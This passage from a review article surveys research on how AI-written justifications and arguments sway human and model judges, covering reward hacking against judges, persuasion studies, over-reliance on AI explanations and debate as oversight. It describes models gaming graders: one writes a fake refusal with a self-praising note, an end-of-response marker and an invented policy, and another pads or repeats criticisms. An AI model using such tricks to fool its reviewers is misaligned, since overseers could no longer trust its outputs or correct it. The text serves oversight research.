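The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They question how strongly the incentive shows up in ordinary training on hired reviewers' verdicts.

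### Outputs that also fool a stronger judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how checking a gullible reviewer's decisions with a stronger reviewer can fail. The researchers treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score replies to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict those scores, then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

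Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Models trained with a judge that scored immediately eventually got nearly perfect scores from it, while their scores from the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell. This drop revealed ordinary reward hacking. Using a larger judge that scored immediately delayed the problem but didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from one of the trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy in all of them. For example, when asked for an essay on habits for success, the model refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then added an apparent end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly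 this request. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this strategy did not stop it from working.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged here by GPT-4.1, the model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of replies, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sections, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

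A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training gave little warning that a model could learn to fool it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an immediate judge scored 87.8 and the reasoning judge behind the fake refusals scored 85.9. Both scores were measured on ordinary replies, not on replies from a model trained to please the judge. A reviewer's *f* could be misleading in the same way if it is measured only on a model's early flags.

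The reasoning judges learned by copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and may have copied its blind spots too, which could explain the carry-over. Judges that learned to reason without those examples led to ordinary reward hacking, which gpt-oss-120b caught. But copied blind spots don't explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled.

All the judges here were models. A person would have noticed at once that there was no essay, but a bad justification for a flag would be harder to spot, because a justification is supposed to be an argument that the model is right. The note praising the refusal was also such an argument, and it worked on judges stronger than the model that wrote it.

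### Too many criticisms, then the same ones again

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to criticise two replies and choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice was not enough, because even leading models gave flawed criticisms for 20% to 30% of their correct choices. With two options, a model can easily be right for a bad reason. The same applies when a model correctly flags a yes-or-no label, and a reviewer may accept the flag despite its faulty justification.

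They therefore added a reward for matching the criticisms that people had written. At first they measured recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model also made. The model learned to produce far too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results.

Recall doesn't penalize bad criticisms. Suppose a person made four criticisms. If a model makes five and three of them match, its recall is 75%. If it makes 30 and covers all four, its recall is 100% despite the 26 useless ones. In the flagging formula, this is like setting the penalty *b* to zero, so that any flag with some chance of acceptance is worth raising.

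Wang and colleagues then tried F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's criticisms that match a human one. In the invented example, F1 is 67% for the list of five and 24% for the list of 30, so padding the list lowers the score. Late in training, however, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its output became very long, and it chose the better reply less often even as its reward for criticisms went up.

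Repeating criticisms can raise a model's score if the grader counts every repeat as another match. If the model with five criticisms states each of its three good ones five times, 15 of its 17 criticisms match, and F1 rises from 67% to 81% without any new points. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the grader to check for repeats first.

These were criticisms of chatbot replies, and an automatic grader compared them with human-written ones, so no reviewer had to be persuaded. They resemble over-flagging in how they are counted. A model rewarded for each accepted flag could report one faulty scoring rule as 50 separate label errors, or reword a rejected flag and resubmit it. A penalty for rejected flags would discourage resubmitting but not splitting one error into 50, since the reviewer would be right to accept all 50 flags.

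### Persuading people with facts

The largest study of AI persuasion tested how well models persuade people rather than other models. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Political opinions have no answer key, so *t* and *f* can't be calculated from these experiments, but the researchers did check the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made.

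Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models for persuasion. Having models imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. For the second method, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

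Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that choosing among drafts this way added 2.3 points to an average opinion shift of 7.3 for two open models. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that commercial developers had already trained extensively, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

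Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Focusing on facts also worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. When told to focus on facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

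The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also lowered the share of their claims that were true. The models persuaded participants by making more factual claims.

A reviewer's situation is somewhat different, because they have to judge whether a claim is correct and usually read a fixed text instead of holding a conversation. A fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation with it. But a justification full of specific details has the same appeal as those conversations, and each detail gives the reviewer one more thing to check.

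## How far does a wrong explanation move a reviewer?

An explanation can mislead a reviewer even if the model that wrote it was never trained to persuade. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this on 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. Their benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), keeps the image, the question and the proposed answer fixed and changes only the explanation, so any consistent difference in the verdicts comes from the explanation.

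The main test has 180 questions about medical scans, charts and pictures that models often misread. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly, then wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words for its answers. Plain explanations just give reasons. For a chart of national income per person, one plain explanation is that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's just above it, so Ethiopia is second from bottom. Other explanations show the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote while answering, or use one of 41 persuasion techniques, from expert endorsement to threats.

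The judges saw the image and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two favourable verdicts count as acceptance.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted (*t*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | *t* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 points |
| **Plain** | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 points |
| **Original reasoning** | 88.3% | 71.4% | 16.9 points |
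| **Persuasive** | 87.4% | 70.1% | 17.3 points |
| **Generic filler** | 74.9% | 54.5% | 20.4 points |
| **From another question** | 46.0% | 25.5% | 20.5 points |

Plain explanations lowered the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, a drop of 12.7 points. Deliberately persuasive explanations lowered it by 12.5 points, so the persuasive techniques added nothing on average. Three models rated how rhetorical each technique was, and the ratings did not correlate with how well the techniques worked. Threats were rated the most rhetorical and densely packed information the least, yet both were among the most effective. A filter for manipulative language would therefore miss many of the explanations that mislead judges.

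The judges responded to the content of the explanations. Generic filler made them slightly less likely to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them reject far more answers, both right and wrong. Even after calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", judges accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when filler was added.

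### A lower bar for acceptance

A judge might accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling them from right ones, or because it has become readier to accept anything. Cai and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory. Imagine that a judge gives each answer a private score for how right it looks. Right answers tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts every answer that scores above a certain bar. In terms of *t* and *f*, the two measures are

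$$d' = z(t) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(t) + z(f)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The first measure, *d*′, is the distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers. A larger *d*′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second, *c*, is how far the judge's threshold for accepting an answer is above the midpoint between those averages. A lower *c* means the judge accepts answers more readily.

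Based on the average rates in the table, a plain explanation lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises *d*′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues instead calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged the changes. They found that *c* fell by 0.39 and *d*′ rose by 0.04, though the margin of error for the change in *d*′ includes a modest improvement or a modest decline. The judges clearly became more willing to accept, but not clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong.

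The simpler measure, *t* − *f*, fell by two points even though *d*′ rose slightly. As the threshold drops, both rates approach 100%, and *t* has less room to rise than *f*.

Overall accuracy doesn't show most of the damage. With a plain explanation, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers, but also about 9 more of the 84 right ones, which offset most of the loss. Accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% without explanations to between 56.4% and 56.7% with the three plausible kinds. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became up to 6.7 points more accurate even though its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points.

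The plain explanations raised *t* by 10.7 points and *f* by 12.7. Justifications with the same effect in a label dispute would improve the labels only if more than about 54% of the flags were right. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, 27% of the flags that the verifier could settle were right. The comparison is only an illustration, because the JUPE judges saw one proposed answer and no existing label to compare it with.

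### Judges and instructions that resisted

Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, but generic filler had much the same effect, so the arguments themselves seem to have mattered little. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and its *d*′ improved, but *d*′ also improved with filler. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, plain explanations lowered Luna's rejection rate from 75.0% to 70.8%.

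Explanations for wrong answers could still sway judges that were good at the questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly, at 73.9%, but its rejection rate for wrong answers still fell by 8 to 10 points when it saw explanations. Cai and colleagues also built a set of 70 easy questions, on which the judges averaged 93.2% accuracy. On this set, persuasive explanations for deliberately wrong answers reduced the rejection rate from 84% to 77%. The effect was about half as large as on the main set, but it appeared in 11 of the 14 judges, including one that had answered every easy question correctly.

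Judges rejected even fewer wrong answers when the explanation pointed to specific evidence. In the photograph questions, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw a plain one. The figure fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named. The box marked a real object, but not the one the question asked about. A model can mislead a reviewer in the same way by quoting a real line of code that doesn't support its conclusion.

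Cai and colleagues tried to protect 10 of the judges from persuasive explanations by adding one sentence to their instructions. Without the added sentence, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when there was no explanation and 24.4% when there was a persuasive one. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the second figure to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive raised it by less than one percentage point, and asking them to summarize the explanation did not raise it on average.

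The results varied a lot between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point. The solve-first instruction was a weak version of solving first, because the judge already had the explanation and could output only the letter of its verdict, so it couldn't write out its own answer.

The researchers set the commercial judges to their lowest level of reasoning, so these models might do better at a higher setting. When six open models reasoned step by step before deciding, reading an explanation still led them to rate wrong answers higher, although the effect was somewhat smaller.

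### Challenges to a model's own answer

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied a setup closer to a label dispute. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different answer from another model. About half of the original answers were right. The challenging answer was always right when the original was wrong, so the results give *t* and *f* directly.

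Some challenges came as a message from a user. In another set-up, the model received its original answer and the opposing one side by side and chose between them as a neutral judge.

| Form of the challenge | Right challenges accepted (*t*) | Wrong challenges accepted (*f*) | *t* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Side by side** | 55.7% | 31.1% | 24.6 points |
| **User gives full reasoning** | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21.2 points |
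| **User gives half the reasoning** | 51.9% | 34.3% | 17.6 points |
| **User gives only the answer** | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15.3 points |
| **"Are you sure? I think the answer is C."** | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22.0 points |
| **"The answer should be C."** | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17.2 points |

The same argument succeeded less often when the reviewer saw both answers in a neutral side-by-side comparison than when the argument came as a user's message. For wrong challenges with full reasoning, the success rate fell from 45.2% to 31.1%. Right challenges also succeeded less often, but the drop was smaller, so reviewers were better at telling right challenges from wrong ones. GPT-4o mini was the exception and accepted more challenges in the side-by-side comparison.

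Bare assertion was the most persuasive approach. When the user stated that the answer should be C, the models gave up three-quarters of their correct answers. This is partly deference to users, so a reviewer who gets flags from a model may be less likely to agree. But a model that receives flags as user messages would probably accept more of them, both right and wrong.

Full reasoning was more informative here than the explanations in JUPE. It raised *t* by 34.7 points and *f* by 28.8 compared with giving only the answer. When another model scored a sample of the arguments for quality, successful challenges tended to score higher than the answers they replaced, and unsuccessful ones tended to score lower than the answers they challenged. Even so, if a reviewer of flags responded the same way, adding the reasoning would improve the labels only if more than about 45% of the flags were right.

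### A false note from an expert

Some cues sway reviewers without offering any argument. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges a record of an AI agent's work and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They then added a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the verdict. The expert's verdict always contradicted the one the judge had reached without the note.

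A wrong note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had transferred correctly, then failed the agent anyway. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the judges' records with and without the note. According to the panel, in most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges (67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7), the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then changed its verdict to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too soon or invented evidence. The Claude judges' reversals were somewhat more common when they had investigated for longer, so asking a reviewer to check more thoroughly may not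 help.

The wording and the claimed source both mattered. In a more detailed test with Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge that an error was present influenced it much more than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" influenced it more than "might". Claims attributed to a domain expert had the most influence, and those attributed to an earlier AI judge had the least. In a label dispute, this could favour either side, because a confident flag is a claim that the label is wrong, but the label is also an earlier verdict and may be attributed to an expert.

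On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work. A flag against a "correct" grade may therefore be more likely to succeed than one against an "incorrect" grade.

With Sonnet 4.6, right notes also corrected 30% of the verdicts that would have been wrong, while wrong notes reversed 18% of those that would have been right. Adding an instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the harmful reversals to 5% and the helpful ones to 12%, so the gap between them shrank from 12 points to 7. The instruction made the judge less responsive to both kinds of note, but no better at telling them apart.

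### People checking facts with AI help

Evidence that people rely too much on AI explanations goes back to early ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims were hard to judge because people had written them to fool others. Some workers got an explanation from GPT-3.5, which reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Others got relevant passages from Wikipedia or no help.

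| Help given | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| **Explanation** | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| **Wikipedia passages** | 79% | 54% | 73% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had guessed. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted sources, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

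Explanations and passages led to almost the same overall accuracy, but only because most of the explanations were right. If half had been wrong, accuracy would have been about 61% with explanations and 67% with passages, judging by these figures. People were faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half with passages.

Google DeepMind researchers found a similar pattern with a much better assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It was 87.7% accurate alone, compared with 75.1% for people alone. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

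In one experiment, different groups of people saw different parts of the assistant's output. Those who saw its reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the assistant was right, up from 71.3% with no help. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and had no significant gain overall. These results came despite a warning in the interface that the information could be misleading.

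The only version that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong showed the search results and selected quotations without the reasoning or verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people with no help, a difference too small to be reliable. The evidence was informative, while the reasoning and verdict also made people more likely to accept mistakes.

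As the participants gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence level, now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), looked at 122 items on which a model had low confidence. When people saw the model's output, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. One form of help, top-2 assistance, raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and did not significantly change it when the model was wrong. Many of the people who adopted a wrong answer would presumably have been wrong anyway.

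These tests selected difficult cases where the model was unsure, whereas a model usually flags a label because it is confident the label is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing evidence-only help on confidently wrong answers, which may never reach a human reviewer if the system only forwards cases where the model is unsure.

### Experts given wrong advice

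Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

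In a more recent trial, according to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice if they wished. One group's advice was free of errors, while the other's contained serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk on the research, reports a drop in accuracy of 14 percentage points.

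The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* states that the comparison group had access to error-free advice, although the summary describes that group as unassisted. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from good advice raising that group's scores, rather than from errors lowering the other group's. The trial does show that these doctors missed some of the mistakes even after a course on AI.

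### When the reviewer wrote the disputed label

In most of these experiments, the reviewer had no stake in the answer. But in a label dispute, the reviewer may be the person or model that wrote the label. They may be reluctant to admit a mistake, which would offset some of their tendency to defer to the flag.

There is some evidence of this in models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models changed their answers after receiving advice 17.2% of the time if they could see their original answer, and 33.2% of the time if it was hidden. When the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one, the models usually abandoned it, so they were not just copying what they saw. Results from Brown and colleagues also hint at this. On the two sets of tasks where Sonnet 4.6 had done the work under review, false notes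 changed its verdicts less often than Opus 4.7's.

The rebuttal study suggests the opposite tendency. Its models could see their own answers and reasoning, but still gave up 45.2% of their correct answers when a user argued against them, and 75.7% when the user simply asserted a different answer. The two studies used different models and different kinds of advice, so they don't show which tendency would be stronger when the challenge comes from another model.

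There is less evidence about people. The physicists who supplied the questions for *TheoPhysEval* acknowledged errors in their own solutions, but not in response to a model's arguments. No published experiment appears to have compared how people rule on flags against their own labels with how they rule on flags against someone else's.

Attachment alone would not make a reviewer better at telling right flags from wrong ones. Suppose it halved both acceptance rates in the earlier example of merely persuasive justifications, from 80% to 40% for right flags and from 50% to 25% for wrong ones. If half of the 100 flags were right, the net gain in correct labels would drop from 15 to 7.5. If only 20 were right, the original rates would produce a net loss of 24 correct labels, and attachment would reduce that loss to 12.

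## Does a counter-argument help the reviewer decide correctly?

In most of the cases described so far, one adviser gave the reviewer an explanation and nobody argued back. Researchers call this set-up consultancy. A flag with a justification is a form of consultancy, and an obvious remedy is to let a second model reply.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two competing models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and one model's win is the other's loss.

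"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two models advising someone on where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply narrows the dispute to a single point, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

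The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth, because its opponent could expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI safety via debate" also works out what a limited judge could decide if both models played perfectly. Suppose the models are asked how many prime numbers there are below a million. The first model gives a total for the whole range and one for each half. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and the second model points to it. After about 20 halvings, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In general, a judge who can only do computations of manageable length could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems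 with far too many steps to check one by one. With a single unopposed model, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are easy to check. But this result assumes that the second model can always identify which half is wrong.

### A second model to defend the label

In a label dispute, the second model would defend the label. In the second-largest-value example, it would answer the flag about the list 5, 5, 3 by quoting the task description's line on repeated values. The reviewer could then check that line without having to think of looking for it. The second model would also have a reason to search for evidence in the label's favour, as Dewatripont and Tirole recommended for human advocates.

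But when the flag is right, the same defender has to argue for a wrong label, and a clever defence will lower *t*. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer accepts 80% of right flags (*t*) and 50% of wrong ones (*f*), so discrimination is 30 points. It stays at 30 if the defender lowers both rates by 20 points, but rises to 55 if the defender lowers *t* by 5 points and *f* by 30.

Developers could avoid forced defences by letting the critic agree with the flag. Some of the experiments below assign each model a side, and others let the models choose. The latter are closer to a real label dispute in this respect, because a real flagging model chooses which labels to dispute.

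### Early results with a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read, but they could show the judge short verified quotations. Many participants were competitive debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were equally accurate after debate and consultancy.

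*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between models helped judges decide correctly. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 54%. The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 drafts and choosing the one rated highest by a scoring model. This lowered the AI judge's accuracy in consultancy but raised it in debate, where the extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were arguing for the right answer. Pressure to persuade may therefore help a reviewer decide correctly if an opponent argues the other side.

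The hidden text makes these results hard to apply to labels. A debater could win by revealing a quotation the judge could not otherwise see, but a reviewer can usually see the whole example. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews later research that found smaller gains or none when the judge could see all the relevant information.

### When a critic helps

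Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding any information from the judge. A strong model wrote a program or answered a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, then argued for its answer. A second copy of the model acted as critic and chose whether to agree. A weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

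They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones. It penalises a judge for accepting everything. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts them all is 75% accurate, but has an F1 of 86% on right answers and 0% on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 43%.

Debate raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and had no significant effect on the other two. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking in the reviewed transcripts where it reached the right verdict.

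| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5** | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash** | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| **Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B** | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| **gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B** | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
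| **Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B** | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

With simpler instructions, the judge did better in the consultancy version, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, mistaken acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while mistaken rejections hardly changed. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed. The Opus judge was a partial exception. When it saw no arguments, it was too reluctant to accept answers, and its largest change from that baseline was to accept more right ones.

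Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the problem and the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pair. The critic was slightly worse than the judge alone, and the judge checked much less when there was a critic.

Whether a pair benefited depended on how the critic compared with the judge. In every pair, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but two pairs still didn't benefit, so that advantage wasn't enough. There were only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

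A single critique provided almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who also saw the later rounds. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent adviser to the consultancy didn't close the gap with debate.

These results suggest a short procedure for label disputes, with one flag, one independent critique and a decision. Before using it, developers could measure both conditions on examples with known answers. They should not expect the judge to correct many of the critic's mistakes, because judges in the successful pairs ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues also found that debate transcripts exposed mismatches between task descriptions and tests in another coding benchmark, which they then audited and repaired. Debate can evidently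 help find faulty labels, but that audit doesn't provide *t* or *f* for flags.

The judge in the experiment saw roughly what a reviewer sees in a label dispute, but nobody had trained the models to win. Programs and puzzles are also easier to check than an essay grade or a medical judgement. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics could help with vaguer tasks too, but did not test this.

### Human judges gain, AI judges vary

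*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. One pair, for example, concerned whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned to defend one statement, and chose again.

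Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The study had 507 participants, but they were spread over five experiments. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The debate group started below 50%, so people changing their minds at random would have moved its accuracy up towards 50%. If 92 people guessed, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 53 of them (57.6%) would be right. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance in samples this small.

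Combining several people's verdicts may help more. When the researchers pooled answers into group votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy in one experiment, where people were right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate and 62.2% after talking it over. In a label dispute, collecting separate verdicts may work better than convening a panel.

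Results for AI judges varied by model. This table shows accuracy before and after a debate, with no attempt to influence the judge's starting beliefs.

| AI judge | Before | After | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| **GPT-4o** | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
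| **Gemma-3-4B** | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges already knew much more than the human participants, so they had less to gain. That doesn't explain Gemma's collapse, but a small model may be unable to follow a dispute between two much stronger ones.

Carro and colleagues also wrote a right or wrong general belief about each topic into the AI judges' instructions. With a right belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after a debate. With a wrong one, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, as if the judge had mainly used the arguments that fit the belief it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a wrong belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A reviewer told to trust the existing label might side with its defender too readily, and a counter-argument would then protect wrong labels as well as right ones.

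### Manipulation with an opponent present

An opponent can point out a false claim, but may not cancel the effect of a misleading style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. Two models accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques: extra length, unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies, or an emphasis on early information that made later evidence harder to judge fairly.

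On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The individual estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study doesn't show which technique works best, or whether any particular one works.

The researchers gave the techniques to the guilty suspect's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, so the effect didn't depend on the debater being right. Using similar techniques in justifications would raise both *t* and *f*.

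Two features of the design may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers first showed the debates to six AI judges and kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also rewrote the manipulated side's statements without changing the opponent's, so the opponent was still answering the original arguments and could not object to the jargon or fallacies. An opponent able to respond to the new statements might have done better. On the other hand, the manipulation came from simple instructions, and a model trained against human judges might find more effective methods.

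People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of participants who saw a manipulated debate identified the manipulated side. The researchers asked about manipulation after the verdict, so recognising the manipulation may have helped people resist it, or people may have been more willing to call a side manipulative if they had already rejected that side.

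Verdicts were also more accurate when the guilty suspect's accuser spoke first (63%) than when the innocent suspect's accuser did (41%). But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so this gap could partly reflect which stories were easier. Showing reviewers of flags the two arguments in random order could keep any order effect from consistently favoring one side.

Liu and colleagues had no consultancy group, so their experiment doesn't show whether an opponent reduced the effect of manipulation. It shows only that manipulation can still have some effect when an opponent is present.

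### Letting the models concede

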